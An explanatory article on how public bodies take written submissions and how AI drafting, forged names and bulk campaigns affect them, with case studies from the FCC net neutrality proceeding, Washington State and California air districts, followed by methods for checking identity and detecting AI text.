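# AI-generated content in parliamentary inquiries and public consultation submissions

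## How public bodies take written evidence, and what language models change

Parliamentary committees, regulators and planning authorities often ask the public for written information and opinion before they recommend or decide something. A document sent in reply is a submission, which the UK Parliament calls written evidence and US federal agencies call a comment. The process is much the same under either name. The receiving body (the committee, regulator or authority) announces a subject and a deadline, anyone may write in, and staff have to deal with whatever arrives. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have been drafting submissions with language models, the kind of software behind such chatbots. This may help people who are intimidated by formal proceedings, but it has also put false statements into public records and made it far easier to write letters in bulk.

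### A submission to a parliamentary committee

The Australian Senate, the upper house of the country's parliament, gives its committees inquiries more often than any other task, according to *Committees*, a chapter of its guide to procedure. Committee members take submissions, hear witnesses and report their findings.

A recent example is the Select Committee on Information Integrity on Climate Change and Energy, which the Australian Senate set up on 30 July 2025. Its terms of reference listed eight matters to look into. The committee advertised the inquiry on its website, wrote to organisations and individuals, and asked for submissions by 12 September, about six weeks after it was set up (Australian Senate, 2026). The News and Media Research Centre at the University of Canberra, which surveys news audiences, sent one of the submissions.

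The Parliament of Australia advises submitters to address at least some of the terms of reference, give their own perspective and stay within four or five pages. It also asks them to propose remedies, because committees look in submissions for ideas they can turn into recommendations. Anyone who uploads a document through the Senate's website immediately gets an email confirming only that the secretariat, the committee's permanent staff, has received it. The committee's members then decide whether to accept the document and whether to publish it, according to Senator David Pocock's public guide, *Important information about making a submission*.

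Acceptance can bring a submission under parliamentary privilege, the immunity that shields parliamentary proceedings from actions such as defamation suits. Australian Emergency Law's *Today's correspondent* (2018) quotes the Parliament's guidance, under which the content gains protection "only after the committee has accepted it". From then on, nobody can use the words against the writer in court. The Australian Senate's *Rights and responsibilities of witnesses before Senate Committees* traces the legal basis to section 49 of the Constitution and the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987.

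The climate committee accepted and published 243 submissions, including the Canberra centre's as Submission 4. In Senate inquiries, secretariat staff then process the submissions, analyse and collate the evidence, and draft briefing material and reports, according to the Australian Senate's *Committee Office*. The committee also questioned the centre's director, Sora Park, at a hearing on 17 February 2026. The first chapter of the committee's report lists climate change or the environment among the main topics Australians named (35 per cent) when asked what misinformation they had encountered in the past week. A footnote cites page 5 of Submission 4 and the transcript of Park's evidence.

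A parliamentary report included a figure from a submission and cited its source. This is how the process is supposed to work, but a false figure could enter a report the same way. Downie (2026) reports in *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* that some submissions to this inquiry contained fake content that their writers had generated with AI.

### A comment on a US rule

US federal agencies write binding regulations under powers that Congress gives them, following procedures set out in the Administrative Procedure Act. They usually use notice-and-comment rulemaking. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida breaks section 553 of the Act into three steps: the agency gives notice of a proposed rule, takes public comments on it, and publishes a final rule that responds to every significant comment.

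Suppose a hospital engineer objects to a limit that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants to place on a sterilising gas. A working group from across the EPA's offices will already have worked on the rule for some time, as *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (Gehrke and Paz, 2024) describes. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The engineer then generally has 30 to 60 days to respond, though a complex rule may stay open for 180 days or more, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). Agencies generally have no legal duty to consider a late comment.

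The engineer files on Regulations.gov, the portal that most agencies use, and the comment joins the docket, the public file for that rule. Other agencies run their own systems, so *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) draws on Regulations.gov and 15 agency-specific systems for its 42.3 million comments, which were sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received 30.6 million of them.

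EPA staff now sort and analyse the comments. Suppose the engineer has shown that the limit would close the only sterilising plant in the region. The agency can keep the limit and explain why, change it, or abandon the rule. If the change is major, it can publish a supplemental proposal. Its decision must rest on the rulemaking record, which consists of the comments and the data, expert opinion and facts the agency has collected. The final rule opens with a preamble that responds to the major criticisms. Courts read the Act as requiring those responses, and they have overturned rules that lacked a reasoned explanation. A Senate committee has no comparable duty and can leave a submission out of its report without explanation.

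It is less clear how much comments influence rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Spangher and colleagues report more influence. They found that agencies took wording directly from 10.8% of the comments on provisions they had modified and 26% of the comments on provisions they had newly added. The results differ partly because Spangher and colleagues started from text that had changed, while Love also counted citations in which an agency was explaining why it had refused a change. Spangher and colleagues' figures are approximate, because a language model judged whether agencies had used a comment's wording, and people who checked 70 of its judgements agreed with 80% of them.

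### Evidence and votes

In both procedures, submissions are meant to supply facts, experience or argument. The Office of the Federal Register says an agency may not base its final rule on whether more comments supported or opposed the proposal. One letter about the sterilising plant can therefore outweigh ten thousand that only ask the EPA to stop.

One reason for the rule is that the number of submissions is a poor guide to what the public thinks. People who write in are not a representative sample of the population, as Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's first months, points out. Another reason, from Aida, is that officials who have to answer an objection in writing, rather than tally it, may discover a gap in their own reasoning, much as a teacher does when explaining a subject to a class.

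People still count submissions. When the Senate opened an inquiry into AI data centres, the Australian Greens' *Submission Guide* told supporters that they did not need to be experts and added, "the more community voices, the better". Downie introduced the climate committee's findings by citing 247 submissions and 11 days of hearings, though the committee's report lists 243 submissions and ten days. Advocacy groups organise mass comment campaigns, in which many people send identical or similar submissions, usually from a template. Brookings mentions research that likens these campaigns to lobbying Congress, and notes that most observers, with the notable exception of the legal scholar Nina Mendelson, see little place for them in rulemaking decisions.

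Elected politicians have more latitude here than agencies do. No rule stops a senator from taking five thousand letters as a sign of strong feeling, and it may be sensible to do so if five thousand people really sent them. But this gives people a reason to inflate the number of letters, since a large number matters politically even where the law gives it no weight.

### What a language model does

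A language model is a program that produces text by predicting the next word or part of a word. Given some opening text, it calculates a probability for each possible continuation, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it to follow instructions, so that it responds to a request for a letter by writing one.

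That basic step does not check whether a sentence is true. On subjects that the training text covered heavily, the probable continuation is usually also true. On subjects it covered thinly, such as a small council's bus budget, the program can still produce what looks like a proper citation, with an author, a journal and a year. The result may be an invented reference, meaning a citation to a work that does not exist or does not support the claim. In an early example from Brookings, Steve Balla, a professor who studies rulemaking, asked ChatGPT for his biography. It got his field right but placed him at the wrong university and credited him with a book he had not written.

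That version of ChatGPT had no internet connection. Current chatbots can search the web and read documents before they answer, and they make this kind of mistake much less often. They can still misreport a source they have found, and many people paste in an answer without opening the links. The prose is equally smooth whether or not the answer is accurate, so readers have lost a cue they used to rely on. In 2023, a submission to the Australian parliament contained AI-generated passages that made false allegations. Richard Pye, the clerk of the Australian Senate, said its contents had "seemed plausible", as iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* reported.

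The cost of producing submissions has changed at least as much as their accuracy. The Brookings writers asked ChatGPT for several paragraphs objecting to a Department of Labor proposal and got text comparable to a typical campaign letter. It produced a supportive version just as quickly. A 400-word letter is roughly 550 tokens (word fragments), so at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten thousand differently worded letters would cost about $55. People spending half an hour on each would need 5,000 hours. Campaign organisers can now get individually worded letters for the price of a template. Previously, they had to choose between identical letters, which were cheap but easy to recognise, and individual ones, which took much longer to write.

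### False content, false authorship and volume

People tend to group three different problems under the label "AI submissions". A submission may contain something false, it may come from someone other than the person named on it, or there may be too many submissions to read. Each problem can occur without the others, and all three existed before language models. An imaginary state inquiry into cuts to rural buses can illustrate each one.

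Alan, a retired driver, writes to the inquiry under his own name. He asks a chatbot for research linking bus cuts to missed hospital appointments and copies in a reference to a 2019 study that does not exist. Alan is a real person who means what he says and has sent only one letter, but the letter contains a false reference. He could have done similar damage without a chatbot by misremembering a figure from a newspaper.

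Suppose a lobbyist for a coach company sends an inquiry a submission in which every figure is correct, but files it as Maria Costa, a name from an old customer list. Costa has never heard of the inquiry. In US terms this is a falsely attributed comment. It misleads the committee into thinking that a passenger has written to it, whether the lobbyist used a model or typed the text himself.

Suppose 6,000 passengers visit a trade union's website. Each spends two minutes answering questions about their own route, then approves an individual letter written by a language model. The letters carry real names and make true statements. The secretariat has four staff and three weeks, so each staff member has 1,500 letters to read. Thirty years ago the union would have handed out identical printed postcards, and the staff could have read one and counted the rest.

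A check for one of these problems may not help with another. Emailing Maria Costa would expose the lobbyist but would not check Alan's study, and looking up the study would not reduce the number of submissions from the union. An AI detector, software that estimates from the wording alone whether a model wrote a text, might flag the submissions from Alan and all 6,000 passengers but miss the lobbyist's if he wrote it himself.

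Large-scale false authorship predates ChatGPT. In the FCC's 2017 proceeding on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, millions of comments carried the names of people who did not exist or had not sent them. Southern California's air-quality regulator has since faced questions about whether comments on its own rules were genuine. Earlier false comments mostly expressed a bare opinion, which agencies could discount without much loss. The Brookings writers worry about false authorship combined with what looks like technical evidence, which a language model can supply. If agencies can no longer tell genuine comments from malicious ones, they may start to discount them all, although the Administrative Procedure Act does not let them dismiss comments wholesale.

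### The case for AI drafting

At a Senate estimates hearing in 2024, where senators question officials about their departments, Pye also urged caution about dismissing AI-assisted submissions out of hand. He called AI "a facilitative technology" and said it could help people who lack the tools to bring a submission to parliament, iTnews reported. These people might include a carer with twenty free minutes, someone who left school at fifteen, or a migrant who can explain a problem clearly in Vietnamese but not in English. The Parliament of Australia already suggests that people who cannot write a submission dictate one to a phone or computer. A chatbot that turns the dictation into orderly paragraphs extends this kind of help.

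Brookings makes a similar argument about US rulemaking, where people have long worried that organised interests crowd out everyone else. Comments that influence agencies tend to follow a professional format that most people have never seen. Brookings gives the example of a hypothetical parent who supports a proposed fireworks rule because fireworks frighten small children and pets, and who asks a chatbot to set that reason out properly. US law does not obviously prevent this, since the Administrative Procedure Act requires only that the commenter be a "person", regardless of who or what drafted the comment.

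Some official advice is now similar. RCLAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a fact sheet from a legal help service for Australia's Royal Commission into Antisemitism and Social Cohesion, says people can use AI to structure material, refine language or summarise key points. It tells them to review the result carefully, keep confidential information out of open AI tools, and describe only their own experiences.

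Pye and the Brookings writers give reasons but don't measure how many people have taken part who would otherwise have stayed silent. There is better evidence on what happens when the model supplies the views as well as the wording. Spangher and colleagues gave models proposed rules and asked how the rules should change. Only 18–30% of the feedback matched points that human commenters had raised. It was general and short on the citations and first-hand experience that people bring. Most of the models also had the same skew. Their feedback overlapped with up to 68% of the claims in comments from government bodies, but with as little as 26% of those from labour unions. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not remove the skew.

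That experiment is closer to the case of someone who types "write a comment on this rule" and sends whatever comes back. It does not cover the parent with the frightened child, who already has a reason to comment and wants help putting it into words. An agency reading the two comments may be unable to tell them apart.

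## Finding out who sent a submission

Staff who cannot tell from the wording who drafted a submission can still find out whether the person named on it sent it. This is often easier, because they can check records and contact the person instead of judging the style. The person need not have written the submission. A union member who reads and approves a letter the union drafted, for example, counts as its sender for the committee's purposes.

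How much it matters who sent a submission depends on how the receiving body uses names. The EPA can check an engineer's claim about a sterilising plant without knowing who the engineer is. A board that receives ten thousand emails asking it to vote no learns very little from them except who wants that vote, so it learns almost nothing if the names are false.

### The 2017 net neutrality comments

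The largest known case of false authorship is the FCC's 2017 proceeding on net neutrality. The agency received more than 22 million comments as it prepared to repeal its rules. The New York Attorney General, Letitia James, investigated them and reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, according to Arbel (2021).

Most of the fake comments came from two sources on opposite sides of the argument. About 8.5 million supported repeal and came from a campaign that the broadband industry paid for. They used the names and personal details of real people without their consent, as Law & Crime reported. Another 9.3 million supported keeping the rules and used invented names. One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of those, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

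The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents a comment, and ran through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T and Comcast. It hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. They were supposed to attract consumers with gift cards and sweepstakes entries, then ask them to join the campaign. Nearly all of the lead generators made up the consumers' responses instead, according to the Attorney General's report (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021).

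More than three years after the net neutrality repeal, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

How much this harmed the decision itself is disputed. A law review article, *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, calls the alarm "over-wrought" and attributes it to a misunderstanding of what rulemaking comments are for. Since federal agencies may not decide by counting comments, eighteen million bare opinions should have had little weight even if they had all been real. The Attorney General's office, however, found that many of the comments had given the FCC "cover" for the repeal. The article's argument is also weaker outside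 federal agencies, such as for a legislature that publishes running totals or a board of local politicians who receive large numbers of emails.

In the same month as the Attorney General's report, Farrell and Schneier wrote in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught the fraud because it was fairly crude. They expected AI to make each fake comment look genuine. A receiving body would then have to rely on checks that do not involve the wording.

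### Metadata and timing

The easiest check uses a submission's metadata, such as when it arrived, which email address sent it, and which IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) it came from. Most systems already collect some of this, and submitters don't have to do anything extra. Staff look for patterns that separate individuals would be unlikely to produce, such as hundreds of submissions arriving at a steady rate through the night.

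In February 2026, Washington State's legislature had to try to find out who had signed in on a bill to put a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million. The legislature's website lets anyone sign in for or against a bill without testifying, and legislators see the totals. Before the bill's hearing in the House Finance Committee, the site had recorded more than 100,000 names against it and fewer than 10,000 for it or as "other", according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026).

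GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition* reported that Senator Victoria Hunt, who had co-sponsored the bill, was listed twice among its opponents. Adam Glickman, an official of a union that supported the tax, appeared to have signed in against it at 4:32 one morning. Invest in Washington Now, a group campaigning for the tax, said it had confirmed more than 100 such cases over a weekend.

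Nearly 200 people contacted the committee's chair, April Berg, about false sign-ins, and her staff then searched the list for repeated names, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*. Berg announced "potentially tens of thousands of instances of fraudulent or duplicate data" in Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (2026). That figure combines fraud with duplicates, which can have innocent causes. Unmitigated Risk's *Duplicates Are Not the Problem* points out that the form did not tell people their entry had gone through, so some would have submitted it again, and that Washington has roughly 800 residents called John Smith. These explanations account for a name that appears two or three times, but not for names that appear 50 or 100 times, which Invest in Washington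 Now's *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say "CON" List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations* also alleged.

*The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), from the same blog, checked more systematically for odd timing on both sides, using 123,289 sign-ins from the public file. About 2,800 names on the opposing side appeared only at night. On the supporting side, 934 sign-ins arrived between 1 and 6 a.m. on 20 February, all under different names, and 807 of those names never appeared in the daytime. Removing the night-only names left 90,408 opponents and 9,112 supporters. The blog concluded that fraud had occurred but had not created the opposition.

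The argument from timing is convincing, because nearly 190 supporting entries an hour for five hours, while most of the state was asleep, needs explaining. The argument from names is weaker. The blog's simulation predicted that about 86% of the night-time supporters would also appear in the daytime list, but most people sign in only once. A nurse who signs in at 3 a.m. after a shift has no reason to do it again at noon. The blog also treats the lack of repeated names among the 934 as suspicious. By its own calculation, this would not be surprising if the names came from a pool of 200,000 to 300,000, and Washington has 7.8 million residents.

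Checking timing also catches only careless fraud, because the blog would have counted false sign-ins spread across working hours as "legitimate". Even so, about 81,000 opponents would have to be false to erase the margin, and nobody has shown anything close to that. Confirmed impersonations make up less than 0.2% of the entries, but this is a minimum because it depends on people noticing their own names.

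IP addresses could settle some of these questions, but the public file didn't include them. A cluster of entries from a commercial data centre looks very different from the same number spread across home connections. The House clerk, Bernard Dean, said his office was investigating and would improve the system. Keeping IP addresses is also risky, because they may let officials trace someone with good reason to stay anonymous.

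### CAPTCHA

Washington's Republicans responded to talk of bots by pointing out that the legislature blocks them. Its form requires a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle or background test meant to tell people from software. This stops a simple program from filling in the form repeatedly and costs the receiving body very little.

However, a CAPTCHA does not verify a visitor's identity, so someone who types a senator's name into the form passes as easily as the senator would. An industry of paid workers also solves the puzzles by hand and submits the forms. They charge $1 to $3 per thousand, according to Unmitigated Risk, so 100,000 false sign-ins would cost $100 to $300. Software can now solve many of the puzzles too.

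The test may give people with poor eyesight or little experience of computers more trouble than it gives fraudsters, though an audio version helps some of them. That difficulty is a drawback for a body that wants to hear from the carers and migrants who gain most from AI drafting, even though the test mostly preserves anonymity.

### Confirmation emails

Staff can then send a message to the address on the form and count the submission only when someone clicks a link in the message. This removes mistyped and invented addresses and makes duplicates easier to handle, since staff can count addresses instead of names.

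A confirmation email proves only that the person who sent the submission controls an inbox. If the lobbyist in the imaginary bus inquiry had given Maria Costa's real email address, the confirmation email would reach her and she could object. But he could instead create a new address in her name and click the link himself. Anyone who owns a web domain can create thousands of addresses and have software click every link.

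Even a plain receipt, like the one the Australian Senate's website sends, would alert Costa if the lobbyist had used her address, and would have kept some people in Washington from signing in twice.

Email confirmation can exclude people who share an email account, have none, or don't check their spam folder before the deadline. If 5% of the 6,000 passengers in the union's bus campaign never click the confirmation link, the inquiry loses 300 genuine letters, possibly more than the number of false ones it keeps out. A body can reduce this loss by marking those letters as unconfirmed and still reading them.

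### The South Coast air district

Staff can also contact people after submissions arrive and ask whether they sent them. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, did this with emails it received about gas heating.

The district had spent nearly two years on two proposals, Rules 1111 and 1121. They would have added fees to new gas appliances, starting at $100 for furnaces and $50 for water heaters. Manufacturers would also have had targets for electric models, which were to make up 30% of their sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. People could still have bought gas appliances. The district estimated that the rules would eventually prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths, more than 10,000 new cases of asthma, and six tons a day of nitrogen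 oxides, which form smog.

Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails against the rules. Its agenda items usually attract only a handful of comments, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times story republished by Government Technology. On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and later sent them back to a committee.

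The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that sells software for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired it. Klink said in a sponsored trade article that the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide". He did not tell the Los Angeles Times who had paid. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, one of the rules' public opponents. This does not prove that the gas company funded the emails.

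Agency insiders also thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The emails' effect is hard to separate from the other influences on the board. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, about 250 people joined the meeting to argue one side or the other, and the federal prosecutor for the area had threatened legal action over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A consultant advertising his services also has a reason to exaggerate what they achieved.

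Besides the volume, several things made staff suspicious. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. The shared address is weaker evidence than it looks, since a campaign platform may send everyone's letters from one address whether or not they agreed to send them. Staff also examined the messages' language and metadata, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

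The agency's cybersecurity team then contacted 172 of the people named and asked whether they had sent a comment or let someone send one for them. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about the letters. The agency decided that five replies were too few to draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

### What three denials out of five can show

Five replies are too few to give a precise estimate of how many comments were false. Three denials out of five is 60%, which would mean 12,000 false comments in a batch of 20,000. If the five were a random sample of everyone named, the 95% confidence interval, calculated by the standard exact method, would run from about 15% to 95%, or from roughly 3,000 false comments to 19,000. If 14.7% of all comments were false, five random people would include three or more denials only one time in forty, and if 94.7% were false,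 they would include three or fewer just as rarely.

That favourable calculation leaves out the 167 people who never replied. People whose names were misused may be more or less likely than the others to answer an email from a government cybersecurity team.

The agency could have received the same five replies, three from victims and two from genuine senders, whether 10% or 90% of the comments were false. If 10% were false, about 17 of the 172 people would be victims and 155 would be genuine senders. Three victims might have replied because they were angry, while only two genuine senders bothered to. If 90% were false, there would be about 155 victims and 17 genuine senders, but only three victims might have replied because most of the victims' addresses came from an old list and no longer worked.

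The check does provide a minimum rate of denials. If staff chose the 172 people at random and everyone who didn't reply had really sent a comment, the rate would be 3 in 172, or 1.7%. Allowing for chance lowers this to about 0.4%, or some 70 comments in 20,000. The minimum also relies on the three people's memories. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said his company had approached more than half a million people through several channels. Someone who tapped "agree" on a phone may not remember sending a comment to an air regulator.

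Sending more emails would be of limited help. To estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points, the agency would need around 96 replies, which means contacting 3,300 people at the same response rate, and the replies would still come only from people who chose to answer. The agency would do better to pick 100 people at random and pursue them by phone and post. If 80 of them answered and 48 said the comment was not theirs, the rate among the 100 would be between 48% and 68%, whatever the other 20 would have said. Sampling error would widen that range for the full 20,000, but the board would know that the problem was large.

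Such a check takes days of staff time and is best done before the vote, while people still remember what they sent. It places little burden on the public, because most submitters never hear from the agency and people who want to remain anonymous can ignore the call.

Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, but no formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote, around March 2026. That month, 22 state and local elected officials made a similar request about both this campaign and one in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Nastri told his board that the agency was considering a "more aggressive" check of the existing comments.

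### The Bay Area emails

The Bay Area case was easier to investigate because it involved far fewer emails. In 2025 a campaign platform called Speak4 sent emails directly to members of the Bay Area Air District's board, calling for more study of the economic effects of the district's rules. The Energy and Policy Institute, an industry watchdog, obtained 85 of them through a public records request.

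San Francisco Chronicle reporters confirmed that at least ten letters were sent without the named person's consent, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026), a reprint of a Sierra Club press release. Anthony Clewis, one of the people named, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

At least ten of the 85 emails (12%) were false, a finding much more informative than anything the South Coast agency learned from its five replies. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) treats all 85 as letters that concerned locals had not written or sent, but the Chronicle's findings establish this only for the ten. Some of the other 75 may have come from residents who agreed to let the platform write for them.

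The Common Sense Coalition, an industry association, ran the campaign with backing from the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron. Green found that Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, when it was campaigning against rules that would phase out gas water heaters. The Chronicle had already published its story by then, and the council did not answer questions about how it used the money. The donation shows a shared interest, but not that Chevron paid for the forged emails. In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year.

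### Logins and proof of identity

The most demanding option is to make people prove who they are before they submit. A mild version requires an account tied to a phone number, and a stricter one uses a government login or a scan of an identity document. The South Coast agency has considered human verification for all submissions and a secure portal for comments.

A strict identity check would have stopped most of the fraud described above. The California student could not have filed 7.7 million comments under invented names, and whoever signed in as Senator Hunt would have needed to get into her account. The check would not stop a company from paying real people to sign its letter.

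Requiring strict proof of identity would also keep out people the receiving body wants to hear from. An employee may know that a plant is breaking its permit but be afraid to say so under a verified name. A migrant without papers may not want to log in to a government site to describe an unsafe workplace. Other people won't bother to find their passport to write one paragraph about a bus route, though a professional lobbyist will complete whatever form is required. Regulations.gov currently accepts anonymous comments, and such a requirement would end that.

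Planners have suggested some compromises. Kelly Hickler, who co-chairs a group on community engagement at the American Planning Association, told Planning Magazine that asking for a ZIP code would provide some verification without collecting much data or deterring people who fear a leak. This may help to filter out people who live elsewhere, but marketing lists usually include addresses, so it would not have stopped the contractors of 2017. Nader Afzalan, who runs a company and teaches at Berkeley, suggested validating people first and then letting them comment anonymously. This would hide their identities from neighbours and employers, but they would have to trust the body that holds the list.

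A body could also accept written evidence from anyone, named or not, and judge it on its content, but require a confirmed identity from people who want to be included in a published count. Washington's form instead produced a public total from names that nobody had checked.

### False names, automation and AI text

News coverage has often called all of the recent cases AI campaigns. The evidence is much better for false names than for AI.

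| Case | False names | Bulk sending | AI-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | Nearly 18 million, by official investigation | Yes | No sign of it |
| South Coast, 2025 | Three people denied sending comments | Yes, through CiviClick | Alleged; the company denies it |
| Bay Area, 2025 | At least 10 of 85 | Yes, through Speak4 | Alleged; not shown |
| Washington State, 2026 | More than 100, by campaigners' count | Suspected from timing and repeated names | Alleged; not shown |

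Suspicion in the South Coast case began with CiviClick's marketing, which called it "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology republished the story under a headline describing the comments as AI-generated, although according to the article nobody knew how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger did not answer the newspaper's first questions, but he later told both the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick had not used AI in this campaign, although it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club said he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. Neither man has published evidence that would settle the question, such as CiviClick's records of how it produced each letter.

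The odd email thanking Nastri for opposing his own rule does not show whether AI was used either. A language model could have produced it, but so could an ordinary mail merge that put the wrong name into a letter meant for an ally. Speak4 also advertises AI features, but that does not show whether they were used to write the letter sent in Clewis's name.

Wilson (2026) reported in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* that the Washington campaign "appears to be" the first driven by an AI-backed system. A person can sign in with a name, contact details and a position without writing testimony, so there may be no text for a model to write. A short script or hired typists could have produced the same repeated names and early-morning entries.

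The distinction affects which remedy a body chooses. By June 2026 some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that might be AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). If CiviClick's denial is true, a perfect AI detector would have passed all 20,000 of the South Coast emails, including the three that people said they never sent.

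## Judging whether a text was written by a language model

Metadata and confirmation emails help show who sent a submission, but not whether a language model drafted it. To judge that, staff usually have only the text, which they can read themselves or run through detection software. People were already bad at recognising generated text by reading it when language models were much weaker than they are now.

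### Human readers

In October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Max Weiss tested whether a US federal website would accept machine-written comments and whether readers would notice them. The comments concerned Idaho's plan to attach work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* describes how Weiss took 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 other states, changed them to use Idaho's place names and its governor's name, and trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on them.

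The model produced 179,034 comments. Weiss read about 2,000 of them, kept the 1,001 most coherent, and had a program file those over four days. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments on the plan. The site appears to have blocked the program's internet address after 897 comments, so the program filed the rest through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss withdrew them all when the comment period closed.

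Weiss then mixed some of these comments with others from the same docket and showed them to 108 online workers, who had first passed a short test on obvious examples. The workers were right 49.63% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They judged most comments to be human, including 69% of the machine-written ones and 67% of the human-written ones. The test was hard because the comments were under 500 characters long and Weiss had already discarded the worst half of the model's output.

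Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a larger test on politicians, which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University ran in 2020. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, wrote more letters using these as examples. A program then emailed 32,398 letters, some by the students and some by GPT-3, to roughly 7,200 state legislators.

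Legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written letters and 15.4% of the machine-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. The two rates were almost identical for letters on gun control and health, but the rate for machine-written letters was about four percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

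A reply is a rough measure of whether the legislator believed the letter was genuine. An office may send a standard answer to a letter it suspects, and more than 80% of the letters got no answer, whether a person or a language model wrote them. A few recipients noticed slips, such as a letter from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father.

Both experiments predate current models. Weiss needed thousands of old comments and a lot of sifting to get 1,001 usable texts, while anyone can now get a better one by asking a chatbot. Current models seldom lose track of who is supposed to be writing, so staff can't count on finding another case like Rebecca's. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may have learned to recognise its habits, but neither experiment could test that, because the habits have changed with each generation of models. The newest models have also become good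 at recognising machine-written text.

### How AI detectors work

An AI detector gives a text a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict such as "AI", "human" or "mixed". Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but leaves more machine-written texts undetected.

Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in June 2026, describes two main approaches. One, used by GPTZero, relies on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely each word is according to a language model, and burstiness, which is how much that measure varies through the text. After "the committee should consider the", the word "evidence" is likely and "weather" is very unlikely. Models tend to pick likely words, so a long stretch of them suggests that a machine wrote the text, but it may also come from a person who writes plain, conventional English.

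Pangram and Originality.ai learn from large collections of human and machine writing. Pangram's developers also look for human texts that the program mislabels as machine-written and retrain it on them.

Staff can now also ask a general-purpose model whether a person or a language model wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models one document at a time, with no web access, and asked each model to list and quote telling features, weigh them, and then decide. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) 94%.

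Desai and colleagues put the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per thousand documents of about 750 words, against $376 for Pangram. At those rates, checking 20,000 submissions of that length would cost $540 with GPT-6.1 Sol or about $7,500 with Pangram.

Staff can confirm a plagiarism checker's result by opening the page that the writer copied. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that an AI detector provides no such page, so nobody can check its verdict against the evidence. General-purpose models at least quote the passages they relied on, but if a model quotes a cautious, tidy sentence as a sign of AI, the submitter can fairly reply that people write such sentences too.

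### Measured error rates

The best detectors now very rarely flag text that a person wrote unaided. Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 passages by established writers, all from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), mostly fiction. In a test by Desai and colleagues on 9,687 human-written documents in English, a newer version of Pangram flagged none and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. One of the study's co-authors works for Pangram, though its finding that general-purpose models match Pangram does little to help the company.

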